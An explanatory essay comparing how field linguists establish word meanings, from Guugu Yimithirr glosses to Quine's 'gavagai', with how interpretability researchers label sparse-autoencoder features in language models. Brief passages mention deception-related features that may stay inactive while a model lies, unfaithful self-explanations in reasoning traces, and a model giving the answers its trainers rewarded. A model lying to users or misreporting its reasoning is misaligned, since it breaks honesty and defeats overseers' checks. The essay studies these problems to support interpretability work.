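# How field linguists establish word meanings, and what their methods offer for decoding the concepts of language models

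## What has to be shown before a word or an internal state counts as understood

In semantic fieldwork, linguists work out what the words of a language mean by questioning and recording its speakers. In interpretability research, computer scientists study what happens inside artificial neural networks. When the network is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, much of the work is explaining what its internal states represent. Both groups see a word or state occur in a limited number of cases and must describe its meaning in a language other people can read.

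Visitors who write down a word can mistake its meaning, as members of James Cook's party did in 1770. While their ship was being repaired at the Endeavour River, in what is now north Queensland, they recorded words of the local language, Guugu Yimithirr. The list in *Cook's Description of Places* has "Maianang or Meanang" for "fire". But *Guugu Yimithirr* (Haviland 2006) gives *yugu* as the word for fire, and the closest word to *meanang* is *minha*, roughly "edible meat". The National Museum of Australia's *Getting it wrong* suggests that people may have been cooking meat over a fire, and the visitors thought their hosts were pointing at the fire. Fifty years later, at the same river, Captain Phillip King wrote down *menuah* for "kangaroo". According to Macquarie Dictionary's *The origin of kangaroo*, he had probably heard *minha* too, used as a general term for an edible animal.

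If both identifications are right (the one with *meanang* rests on a resemblance of sound and a plausible story), then two visitors heard the same word in different scenes and each gave it a wrong gloss, or short statement of its meaning. Neither need have been careless, since meat is cooked over a fire and a kangaroo is an edible animal. Local habits of speech may have added to the confusion. Haviland's *Guugu Yimithirr Brother-in-law Language* explains that speakers put *minha* before the names of edible animals and *mayi* before the names of edible plants, and that a man walking through the bush may point out a plant with *mayi* alone, adding the specific name only if someone presses him. A speaker who pointed out a kangaroo with *minha* alone would have given King just the evidence he had.

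A researcher studying a language model reads text excerpts in which one of the model's internal states, called a feature, became active. The excerpts are about coffee, and the feature is labeled "references to coffee". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that a feature with this label followed the letters "coff", whatever word they began. Most English words that start this way have to do with coffee, so an ordinary sample of text fits both explanations about equally well unless it includes a word like "coffin".

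A rival gloss differs from the proposed one but fits the evidence so far. More evidence of the same kind can't rule it out. A word heard at a hundred campfires with meat on them could still mean either "fire" or "meat". The investigator needs a case that fits one gloss but not the other, such as raw meat with no fire nearby. (The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, with an example about a rabbit, that some rivals can't be ruled out by any case anyone could arrange, but "meat" and "the letters coff" are not rivals of that kind.) *Vocabulary of Australian Aborigines in the Neighbourhood of Cooktown, North Queensland* (Phillips, 1898) lists *minna* as "animal" and breaks down a phrase for "cow or bullock" as animal-temples-wood-with, presumably a description of horns. That phrase rules out both "fire" and "kangaroo" as glosses of *minna*.

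### What a field linguist works with

The native speaker who answers a linguist's questions is called the consultant, and the language they share is the contact language. The simplest method is to ask the consultant for a translation. Majid's *A Guide to Stimulus-Based Elicitation for Semantic Categories* calls this an effective way into a language, but warns against presuming that two words mean the same because one translates the other. A gloss has to use the words of the contact language, which may cover a different range of things. Cook's party borrowed "kangaroo" from *gangurru*, which refers to only one kind of kangaroo, so their gloss was too broad, while King's gloss for *minha* was too narrow. Glosses of *gangurru* still vary. Haviland gives "large grey wallaroo" in one work and "black kangaroo" in another, and the Macquarie Dictionary gives the male of a large black or grey species.

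These glosses differ on the word's extension, the set of things it applies to. Linguists distinguish extension from intension, or sense, the more abstract meaning that determines what belongs in the set and how the word relates to others. Extension is easier to study, because a linguist can show people things and record what they call them. According to Majid, extension is a function of intension, so findings about a word's extension inform an analysis of its intension. They do not determine it completely, since two different senses can pick out the same things.

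A word is also different from a concept, and people can have a concept that their everyday vocabulary has no word for. Everyday Guugu Yimithirr has names for at least ten kinds of kangaroo and wallaby but no word for all of them. A man had to replace many ordinary words with respectful ones around certain of his wife's relatives, and the respectful vocabulary has a single word, *daarraalngan*, for all ten. This suggests that speakers did have the general concept. Where no such second vocabulary exists, Majid points to other behaviour, such as how people sort pictures, as evidence of a concept without a word.

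The respectful word *dyinu* covers hips, knees, elbows and other bony parts of the body, as well as the water rat, the wild pheasant, the worm and a few other small animals. Haviland calls the grouping "surprisingly opaque". Perhaps the uses share an idea that nobody has recovered, or perhaps the word has two separate meanings. We cannot tell which from a list of the things it applies to.

### What a researcher sees inside a model

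A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a long vector of numbers, the activation. Most of these numbers do not stand for anything on their own. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) briefly sets out the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model represents more things than the vector has dimensions, so the representations overlap and each number takes part in many of them.

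Researchers try to undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the activation x is approximated by

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each f(x) is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly that direction is present. A feature is one such entry. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

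‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand part grows when the reconstruction is poor, the right-hand part grows when many features are active at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Neither part measures meaning, so a feature can be anything that helps rebuild the activations with few features active at once. Whether it corresponds to anything a person would call a concept has to be checked separately for each feature.

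Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on text about brain science. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, much as a missing word is weak evidence that speakers lack one.

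Millions of features are too many for people to read through, so researchers have other models write the labels. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the practice to work from 2023 in which GPT-4 described individual neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, from texts that activated them strongly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a current method. The researchers pass a collection of articles through the model and note where a feature is active. They pick up to ten of the excerpts that activate it most, plus five from each quarter of the range of its activations, and ask a labelling model for one sentence describing what the feature responds to. The label is then scored by how well a different model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in other articles. Each excerpt consists of the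 token where the feature is active and up to 32 tokens before it, so the labelling model is given the text that led up to the activation but not what the explained model did afterwards.

Many labelling methods use only a feature's strongest examples. A feature may be active on several kinds of text, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the label then depends largely on which kind happens to be among the top examples. Feldhus and Kopf note that labels are also often too broad. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) warns its judging model about such labels, giving "things" and "important words" as examples.

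A more basic worry is that people find patterns very easily. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews an experiment that Bolukbasi and colleagues ran in 2021 on BERT, an early language model. They took single coordinates of its final-layer vectors, collected the sentences that scored highest on each, and asked annotators whether the sentences had something in common. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, one from each of three collections of text. The samples were small (25 coordinates and 33 random directions), but the gap from 14% is wide. The sentences in a set did resemble each other, but this did not show that the model used the direction that picked them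 out, because sentences that lie close together in the model's space tend to be alike whichever direction is chosen.

### The words a model writes and the states inside it

A linguist can observe what consultants say and do. An interpretability researcher can observe both the model's words and its internal states, which are separate things to decode. The most important words are often in the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its answer.

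A model's use of a word can match human usage when the corresponding internal feature does not, and the reverse is also possible. A model may write faultlessly about coffee and coffins while the feature that researchers have labelled "coffee" responds to the letters "coff" in both words. Conversely, a feature might be active in exactly the situations that people call deception, while the word "deception" means something else in the reasoning trace or never appears there. The nearest published evidence concerns the explanations that models write of their own answers. Feldhus and Kopf report, citing several studies, that these are more plausible than other kinds of explanation but come with no guarantee of faithfulness, meaning that they may not describe the process that produced the answer. Establishing what a word means in the trace therefore does not establish what a feature represents,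 and each needs its own evidence.

Reasoning traces pose a further difficulty because they usually look like English already, so a reader may not think to ask what their words mean. Cook's party at least knew that they did not speak Guugu Yimithirr. When the First Fleet reached Sydney in 1788, the colonists used "kangaroo" with the Dharug people there, not realising at first that Dharug was a different language from Guugu Yimithirr. According to the Macquarie Dictionary, the Dharug took it for an English word meaning "edible animal". Each side thought the word came from the other's language, so neither had a reason to ask what it meant.

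### What "this tracks the human concept" can mean

When researchers say that a word or a feature tracks a concept such as coffee or deception, they may be making any of three claims, and evidence for a weak claim is often cited to support a strong one.

The weakest standard is **same verdicts**, which requires that the word applies, or the state is active, in exactly the tested cases where people would apply the concept. In fieldwork, a consultant gives the verdict. AnderBois and Henderson (2013), in *Linguistically establishing discourse context*, describe the standard task, in which the linguist presents a sentence with a context and the consultant judges whether the sentence is true, or acceptable to say, in that context. For a feature, the verdict is whether it is active. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for the requirement that the concept be present whenever the feature is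 active, and "sensitivity" for the requirement that the feature be active whenever the concept is present. They measured specificity by having another model rate about a thousand activations of each of four features, and reported that sensitivity was harder to measure at scale.

A label written only from texts that activate a feature has no evidence about sensitivity. In *DECODE* (2026), a reviewer examined a feature that was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford". The label "words beginning with sta" fits all three, but it also fits "state", on which the feature was not active. The reviewer noticed this only because the study showed features in pairs, and the other feature in the pair was active on "state". The coffee label fails in the opposite way, because it covers the feature's activations on coffee well enough but not its activation on a coffin.

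**Same boundaries** is a stronger claim. It requires agreement on borderline cases and on how the concept contrasts with neighbouring ones, which a convenient sample seldom covers. Majid gives the example of a language with a "paucal", a grammatical form for a few things, alongside its singular, dual and plural. A linguist would need to find out whether the paucal means exactly four, whether it excludes two, and where speakers switch to the plural. Testing only three canoes and thirty would show perfect agreement with English "a few" without settling any of this. Majid suggests showing speakers pictures of differing amounts of various objects and seeing where their descriptions change. The Dharug took the right approach when they asked the colonists whether cows were kangaroo, because the question tested where the word stopped applying.

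Feature activation comes in degrees, which makes a feature's boundary hard to establish. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was also weakly active on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the model is less confident the concept is present, that the feature responds weakly to related ideas, and that the autoencoder has separated its features badly. The boundary therefore depends on how much activation the researcher decides to count, and human concepts have no equivalent adjustable threshold for comparison.

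The strongest claim is **same role**, meaning that the word or state applies to the same things, enters into the same inferences and leads to the same actions. Words can apply to the same things without having the same role. In Guugu Yimithirr, *mayi* and its respectful equivalent *gudhubay* both mean "food" and presumably apply to the same things, but a man within earshot of his mother-in-law could use only *gudhubay*. Many linguists would call this a difference in social register rather than meaning, but a learner still has to know it and could not discover it by pointing at food.

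Researchers test a feature's role by changing it and observing the effects downstream. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" that seemed to activate in fitting contexts but had unexpected or incoherent effects when the researchers turned it up. The "coff" feature was more consistent, since its activations and effects both concerned those letters, and only its label was wrong. The researchers also found features in different layers that shared the label "references to coffee" but differed both in when they were active and in what they did.

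The difference between the claims matters most for features that bear on safety. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception, and cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature could be active on every passage about liars, and on nothing else, and still be inactive while the model lied to its user.

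## Quine's argument that use leaves meaning open, and the replies

For every pair of rival glosses so far, an investigator could arrange a case that fits one but not the other, such as raw meat with no fire nearby. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine argued that other rival glosses can't be separated this way, because each fits everything that speakers say and would say in any situation. He concluded that there is no fact about which of them is right. This claim, called indeterminacy, is stronger than saying that the right gloss is hard to find.

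### Translation with no help

Quine imagined a linguist studying a language no outsider knows, with no interpreter, no contact language and no knowledge of a related language. He admitted that nobody works in quite this position, since linguists can usually find some chain of interpreters. He chose the extreme case because the linguist's only evidence is then what is happening around the consultant and how the consultant responds.

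A rabbit runs past and the consultant says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess at what the whole utterance means. More listening won't improve the guess much. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Speakers volunteer only one of them at a time, so the linguist hears each in a different set of situations and never learns that a speaker who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". To find out, the linguist has to say the words and see whether the consultant agrees.

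The linguist must be able to tell the consultant's "yes" from "no". In Quine's example, the consultant answers with the Turkish words "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist repeats the consultant's own statements back as questions and takes the usual answer to be "yes". The linguist also tries each word as a reply to the consultant's remarks, since the one the consultant takes more calmly is more likely to mean "yes". If everything afterwards goes badly, the linguist can swap the two meanings and start again.

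The linguist can now ask "Gavagai?" in many situations. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent, paired with the set that would prompt dissent. A stimulation is what reaches the senses, such as a few seconds of light on the eyes. Quine used stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. A stimulation s prompts assent if there is another stimulation s′ such that the speaker would dissent when asked after s′, and would then assent when asked again after s. The change of answer shows that s made the difference. Without this condition, the assent set for "Someone is away tracking a giraffe" would include everything the speaker saw that day, because the speaker would assent all day.

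Even "gavagai" matches the English "rabbit" only approximately. The consultant may assent after just a rustle in the grass because they recognise a kind of fly that lives around rabbits. Or they may plainly see a rabbit's ears but dissent because they wrongly think the linguist is asking about shooting it, and the animal is badly placed for a shot. Quine saw no principled way to separate what speakers know about rabbits from what "gavagai" means to them. The method fails for a sentence like "Bachelor" because the sights that prompt assent depend on whom each speaker knows.

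Still, Quine thought a linguist could translate sentences about what is in plain view, and words for "not", "and" and "or", with ordinary scientific confidence. For instance, a word expresses negation if adding it to any short sentence the speaker assents to produces one the speaker dissents from.

### The noun inside the sentence

So far "Gavagai" has been a whole sentence. Treated as a noun, *gavagai* might apply to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Quine also proposed the single scattered object made up of all rabbits and the abstract property of rabbithood. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, so a linguist can't point to one without pointing to them all.

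The linguist cannot settle what *gavagai* means by pointing to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this is the same *gavagai* as that. To ask the question, the linguist must first translate "is the same as", and that translation can change to suit the noun.

| Gloss of *gavagai* | Gloss of the phrase used for "is the same as" | Answer expected for an ear and a foot of one rabbit | Answer expected for the ears of two rabbits |
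| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rabbit | is the same as | yes | no |
| undetached rabbit part | is part of the same rabbit as | yes | no |
| undetached rabbit part | is the same as | no | no |

A "yes" followed by a "no" eliminates only the bottom row. Quine called the translator's choices about such phrases analytical hypotheses. The linguist cuts utterances into recurring pieces and pairs them with English words and constructions, including plurals, articles and the "is" of identity, so that whole sentences are translated correctly. Quine claimed that more than one set of pairings will do this.

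Quine (1969), in *Ontological Relativity*, took an example from a real language, Japanese. To say "five oxen", a speaker combines a numeral, a classifier for animals and a noun. On one analysis, the classifier belongs with the numeral, making a special "five" for counting animals, and the noun means "ox". On another, it belongs with the noun, which then means something more like "cattle", so the whole phrase is like "five head of cattle". Either way, the speaker uses the phrase to report five oxen.

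### Missing evidence and missing facts

A linguist who has heard "Gavagai" twice may not know whether it means "Rabbit" or "White animal". The linguist only lacks evidence here, and can get it by asking "Gavagai?" when a brown rabbit appears. Quine agreed that such cases have a right answer.

Inscrutability of reference is the claim that nothing settles which things a noun applies to, even after every sentence containing it has an acceptable translation. The rabbit example supports this claim. Indeterminacy of whole sentences is the stronger claim that two translation manuals can fit all the speakers' dispositions but translate the same sentence in ways that nobody could regard as equivalent, and that may even differ in truth value.

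The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out Quine's argument for the stronger claim. The argument starts with two theories of the world, A and B, that agree on everything observable but differ in their theoretical parts. Two translators believe A. One translates the consultant's theoretical talk as A and the other as B, and both translate every observation sentence correctly. According to Quine, nothing in the consultant's behaviour favours either translation. Quine offered no actual pair of manuals, explaining that making one would mean doing the whole work of translation twice, so the claim about sentences has much less support than the claim about nouns.

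Noam Chomsky objected that this was just the familiar point that evidence never forces a single theory on anyone, in physics or elsewhere, and that people don't conclude from it that there are no facts about tables. Quine replied that translation is worse off than physics. Choosing a theory of nature settles what the physical facts are but still leaves the choice between translations open, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

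The reply works only if the relevant facts about a speaker are all facts about dispositions to speak. Robert Kirk similarly objected that the argument about theories A and B yields indeterminacy only for someone who already assumes that matching observation sentences is enough to make a translation correct. Quine restricted the facts to dispositions because his subject was the usage that a community teaches its members. Looking inside one speaker's head would be irrelevant to that subject even if it were possible. An interpretability researcher's gloss, however, is about what a state inside a model represents, so the model's internals are relevant.

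Quine briefly considered the possibility that something in a bilingual's nerves pairs sentences of one language with sentences of the other. He answered that a second bilingual could have a different pairing and still speak both languages in the same way. He may be right, but then each bilingual's pairing is a fact that their speech in either language doesn't reveal. Researchers could look for such a fact inside a language model. They might not find a unique one, since an internal state also needs interpreting and several mechanistic explanations can fit the same network. But the rabbit example shows only that questions and answers leave reference open, not that all other evidence does.

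### Separable, counting and remapping rivals

Rival glosses fall into three kinds, which call for different treatment.

**Separable rivals** differ in some case that an investigator could observe, even if that case is rare or hard to arrange. "Fire" and "edible meat" are separable, as are "coffee" and "the letters coff".

**Counting rivals** are candidate meanings that apply in the same scenes and differ only in how one counts the things referred to and identifies them again later. Quine's examples are "rabbit", "rabbit stage" and "undetached rabbit part". A counting rival still fits the evidence only if the linguist reinterprets a few other expressions to compensate, such as "same", "another" and the numerals.

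**Remapping rivals** change what every word refers to but keep the truth value of every sentence. A toy language with three names and two predicates shows how. Its speakers live with a brown hen, a white rabbit and a white stone.

| Word | Ordinary gloss | Remapped gloss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *tak* | the hen | the rabbit |
| *miv* | the rabbit | the stone |
| *sol* | the stone | the hen |
| *dur* | applies to the hen and the rabbit (the living things) | applies to the rabbit and the stone |
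| *pell* | applies to the rabbit and the stone (the white things) | applies to the stone and the hen |

The sentence *tak dur* is true on both glosses. On the ordinary gloss it is true because the hen is alive, and on the remapped gloss it is true because *tak* names the rabbit and *dur* applies to the rabbit. *Sol dur* is false on the ordinary gloss because the stone is not alive, and false on the remapped gloss because *sol* names the hen, to which *dur* does not apply. Of the other four sentences, *miv dur*, *miv pell* and *sol pell* are true on both glosses, and *tak pell* is false on both.

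The agreement is no accident. Let π be the rule that sends the hen to the rabbit, the rabbit to the stone and the stone to the hen. A name that referred to an object o now refers to π(o), and a predicate that applied to a set E now applies to π(E), the set of things to which π sends the members of E. Since π never sends two objects to the same place,

o is in E exactly when π(o) is in π(E).

So every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and", "some" or "every". Three objects can be rearranged in six ways, including leaving them all in place, so the toy language has five remapped glosses besides the ordinary one. The number grows very fast with more objects.

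The remapping can also fit the consultant's answers after the world changes, provided that remapped *pell* means "is what π sends some white thing to". Suppose someone whitewashes the hen, and the consultant starts assenting to *tak pell*. On the ordinary gloss, the sentence has become true because the hen is now white, while on the remapped gloss it is about the rabbit and has become true because π sends the hen, which is now white, to the rabbit. Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, had a geographical version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, then "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true.

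A remapping has to cover everything at once. If *tak* names the rabbit while *pell* still means "white", then *tak pell* was true before anyone touched the hen, and the consultant dissented from it. (Two networks that translate states into words and back can agree on a wrong code for a similar reason, since each makes up for the other.)

The whitewashed hen also suggests that remappings are wrong because they separate a word's referent from what causes speakers to use the word. The consultant changed the answer because of the hen, but on the remapped gloss *tak* names the rabbit, which had no effect on the answer. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, points out that a theory of reference which requires the right causal link between a word and its referent will exclude remappings like this. It will not exclude the rival meanings of *gavagai*, because rabbits, their parts and their stages are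 all in the same place and all causally connected to the speaker.

Hilary Putnam, who developed the most general form of the remapping argument, answered that "causes" is one more word and can be remapped with the rest. David Lewis replied that the causal link itself must exist, however anyone interprets the word for it. Lewis seems to have the stronger argument. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the room no matter how people interpret "depends". Researchers can check such dependence directly for a feature in a language model. Text about the Golden Gate Bridge activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and nobody has reason to label it "the area 100 miles south of the Golden Gate Bridge".

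### White feet and rabbit ears

Rival meanings that differ in what they count are harder to dismiss, and the best-known attempts to rule them out combine *gavagai* with other words. In 1975 Gareth Evans asked what "white" would apply to if "rabbit" applied to undetached rabbit parts. A brown rabbit with one white foot shows the difficulty. If "white" applies to white things, then "white rabbit" is true of the foot, because it is white and a rabbit part, but any English speaker would disagree. If "white" applies only to parts of white rabbits, this problem goes away, but "white" no longer applies to white houses. If it applies to parts of anything white, then "white rabbit" is true of the toes, because they are parts of the white foot, and English speakers would again disagree.

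Jerry Fodor's 1993 case uses two nouns, "rabbit" and "ear". Any part of a rabbit's ear is also a part of the rabbit. If "ear" applied to ear parts and "rabbit" to rabbit parts, each part of the ear would be both a rabbit and an ear, and no one would assent to that.

Evans raised a problem about tense for the rabbit-stage interpretation. A stage exists only for a moment, so it is unclear how "a rabbit was running" could be true of the stage now sitting still in front of the speaker.

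Philosophers argued about these cases for years before Williams wrote out the odd interpretations in full for a fragment of English. In the interpretation where "rabbit" applies to rabbit stages, a stage's counterparts are the other stages of the same rabbit. "Was running" is true of the present stage if an earlier counterpart was running. A rabbit that spends Tuesday in a hutch has infinitely many stages there, but the total is one if speakers count counterparts as the same. Williams found that this interpretation predicts the ordinary pattern of assent and dissent in all but very unusual contexts.

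For rabbit parts, Williams let "white" apply to a part when that part and its counterparts together have a white outer surface. Under this rule, the white foot of a brown rabbit does not count as white, because the rest of the rabbit is brown. The rule has more trouble with ears, because the parts of an ear have one set of counterparts when the conversation is about ears and another when it is about rabbits, and nothing obvious stops the conversation from shifting halfway through a sentence. Someone tugging the white ear of a black rabbit could then say, as the literal truth, that the same thing is a white ear and a mostly black rabbit, whereas speakers would take that as a joke.

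A consultant's verdicts on sentences with both "rabbit" and "ear" count heavily against the translation "undetached rabbit part" and come close to separating it from "rabbit", although it was originally the standard example of a rival that evidence could not rule out. A defender can keep adjusting the translation of other expressions to save it, and Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard have argued that this is always possible, but each adjustment makes the translation stranger. The defender also can't adjust "and", because its meaning is fixed by Quine's own test.

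The translation "rabbit stage" remains possible. Evans also proposed that a noun should apply to things whose boundaries its speakers respond to. People respond to where one rabbit ends and the next begins, but nobody reacts to the end of a stage. That is a good reason to write "rabbit" in the dictionary, but it rests on simplicity, and no answer from a consultant would contradict another linguist who preferred "rabbit stage".

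### Natural properties and charity

Lewis had a more general way to exclude odd glosses. He held that when several interpretations fit the use of a word, the right one assigns it the most natural property. For example, someone could propose that "green" applies to green things before some future date t and to blue things afterwards. Everything anyone has said so far fits this gloss as well as the ordinary one. Waiting until t would separate them, but someone can always pick a later date. Lewis thought that green things are all of a kind in a way that things green until t and blue afterwards are not, and that this is a fact about the world, not about our habits.

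If so, ordinary glosses are better than remappings, and "rabbit" is a better gloss than "undetached rabbit part". It is less clear that "rabbit" is better than "rabbit stage". In earlier work, Lewis said only that one could write a good grammar with either reading of *gavagai*.

Naturalness is also hard to apply to language models in practice, because people judge it by what strikes them as a kind of thing, and a network that reads tokens may group things differently. Coffee seems a more natural topic than words beginning with "coff", but the feature followed the letters. Lewis's theory can accommodate this, since being spelled with certain letters is a legitimate property. But a researcher who picks the label that looks more natural to a person will sometimes be wrong.

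Davidson started from a different problem, which is that what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and an interpreter knows neither at the outset. Davidson's solution was charity, which means assuming that speakers are rational and that their beliefs make sense given what is in front of them. If a speaker says "Es regnet" whenever it rains nearby, the interpreter assumes the speaker believes that it is raining. Checking many sentences this way soon lets the interpreter match *Schnee* with snow rather than grass. Charity can therefore rule out rival interpretations that use can tell apart, but it can't rule out remappings, which leave the truth of every sentence unchanged. Davidson accepted this, and compared rival schemes of reference to Fahrenheit and centigrade, which are two ways to record the same temperatures.

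Davidson thought that interpreters would also still have to choose between attributing odd meanings and attributing odd beliefs. If someone calls emeralds blue, an interpreter can say that the speaker means "green" by "blue", or that the speaker has a false belief about emeralds. In practice, the speaker's other uses of the word often help to settle the choice. A person who calls emeralds blue but grass green is probably mistaken about emeralds, while one who calls every green thing blue probably uses the word differently. An interpreter can apply the same check to a model that calls a command "safe" when it will delete the user's files. The principle of charity is harder to apply to models, because it assumes that assent shows what the speaker takes to be true, and a model may have learned to give the answers that its trainers rewarded.

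### What people bring to a new word

Quine's linguist prefers the translation "rabbit" to "rabbit part" because he assumes that the consultant probably has short words for the same things he does. Quine thought this was a sensible working rule but warned against mistaking it for a law about speakers. Psychologists have since tested a similar assumption.

In 1991 Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke taught made-up words to two-year-olds who were learning English. If the word named a solid object, such as a plumbing fitting, the children applied it to an object of the same shape in a different material, not to pieces of the original material. If it named a cream or gel in one shape, they applied it to the same substance in another shape. They did this whether or not they had begun to use the grammar that distinguishes "a rabbit" from "some water". Quine had supposed that children needed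 this grammar before they could divide the world into countable things.

Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner compared speakers of English and Japanese in 1997. Japanese grammar does not require speakers to mark the distinction between objects and substances on nouns. For complex objects with an obvious function, both groups chose by shape, even at two years old. For simple solid lumps, the English speakers still chose by shape, while the Japanese speakers were more divided. For substances, the Japanese speakers chose by material more consistently than the English speakers did.

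A linguist and a consultant can therefore expect to agree about a word for a rabbit, but they have somewhat less reason to expect agreement about a word for a lump of wax. However, the experiments can only distinguish between interpretations that would lead people to choose different items. A child who took the new word to mean a momentary stage of a T-shaped thing would have pointed to the same item as everyone else. The results make it likely that people attend to whole bodies, which supports Evans's reason for preferring the translation "rabbit", but they can't rule out the translation "momentary stage of a rabbit". They also don't automatically extend to language models. A model learns from text written by people who have these biases, but it has not spent two years handling objects, so researchers have to test whether it groups things as people do.

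### Why field linguists are rarely in Quine's position

Field linguists usually have a contact language and often have bilingual consultants, and they know from other languages how plurals, classifiers and words for "same" tend to work. Some work monolingually for a time, but they learn the language, and speakers correct their mistakes. Nearly all the errors they have to worry about are ones that further evidence of how speakers use a word could reveal. For example, Captain King wrongly translated *minha* as "kangaroo", and hearing the word applied to a single fish or wallaby might have revealed the mistake.

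Quine replied to the point about bilinguals that a bilingual who writes a dictionary still has to match expressions across the two languages, and so faces the same problem as the linguist. This reply protects his philosophical claim, but it doesn't make fieldwork any less reliable. If the bilingual had taken *gavagai* to mean "white animal", another speaker would have corrected the mistake the first time they talked about a brown rabbit.

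Researchers who question a language model use the language under study as their contact language. This seems to put them in a better position than any fieldworker, but it also makes them likely to take the model's words to mean exactly what they themselves would mean by them, a habit that Quine called homophonic translation. Quine observed that people abandon this habit when it would make the speaker say something absurd, but a model's fluent text seldom sounds absurd.

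### Two arguments that a model's words lack determinate meaning

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that an "ambiguity barrier" stops language models from understanding anything they write. In Nissani's simplified picture, a language pairs each word with exactly one concept, and speakers learn the concepts and the pairing along with the words. A language model learns only how probable each word is after each context. Two communities, such as humans and a race of intelligent ants, could live in worlds so different that they have no concept in common. They could still have equally many concepts, and hence equally many words, and Nissani says the probabilities of their words could match to any desired precision. Since the choice of sounds and letters is arbitrary, the ants could also use the same word forms as the humans. Training on human text would then produce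 the same model as training on ant text. What the model has learned would not determine whether a word stands for the human concept or the ant one, so Nissani concludes that its words are detached from any meaning.

This remapping replaces the world being described as well as what the words refer to. It works only if the ants' affairs mirror human affairs so closely that every sentence is as likely in one language as its counterpart is in the other. Nissani grants that this may be enormously improbable and requires only that it be possible. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the possibility alone. A photograph of one identical twin might be indistinguishable from a photograph of the other, but it is still a photograph of the twin who stood in front of the camera. Similarly, the model learned from human text. The dispute is over whether that history can give its words a meaning, and Nissani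 assumes that it can't.

Nissani also assumes that models contain no set of concepts, but takes brain cells that respond to one person or thing across pictures, words and sounds as proof that people have one. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a similar finding, since it is active on images of the bridge and on its name in several languages. The feature may not be a concept in Nissani's sense, but finding out requires examining the model. Current models that learn from images also do not fit the description of a system trained only on text.

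*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) relies on two premises. The first is that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions. When Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", what she has said depends on whether she meant the animal or the sports equipment. Suppose she means the animal, but everyone else can see that the object is a cricket bat. Her listeners will naturally think she is talking about the cricket bat, but according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye she has still said something false about an animal. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages and something about the speaker has to select one.

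The second premise is that language models have no such intentions. The standard is fairly modest because the intentions can be implicit. The speaker only needs internal units that correspond to things in the world, vary systematically with them, and explain what the speaker says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models fail even this standard, because tokens often are not meaningful units, training rewards only predicting tokens, and the model encodes "bat" as the same vector in both senses.

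The claim about "bat" is true of the vector that a model looks up when it first reads the token, but not always of the activations in later layers, which the model computes from the token and the text before it. Those activations can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Experiments would have to show whether the difference follows the two meanings and whether it affects what the model writes next. So the second premise is partly an empirical claim, by its defenders' own standard. The training objective doesn't settle it, since a network that learns to predict tokens may form many kinds of intermediate states.

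Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reject the first premise. They hold that a speaker can refer by belonging to a community that uses a word. For example, Lucy has heard of Peano only from an unreliable website, which says that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but when Lucy repeats the claim, she still refers to Peano and says something false about him. A model that learned the name from human text might refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy at least has an implicit intention to use the name as her source did. If she instead gave the name to her pet aardvark, her use of it would no longer refer to the mathematician.

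Their own thought experiment resembles Nissani's. English* has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If the statistics of the text were the same, a model trained on English* would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English. This conclusion depends heavily on the statistics staying the same. If English* speakers lived in our world and tried to write the truth, most changes of meaning would change what they wrote. If "hot" meant "cold", for example, they would write that ice is hot. The text stays the same only if the new meanings compensate for one another throughout, as in the toy language, or if the world is different too.

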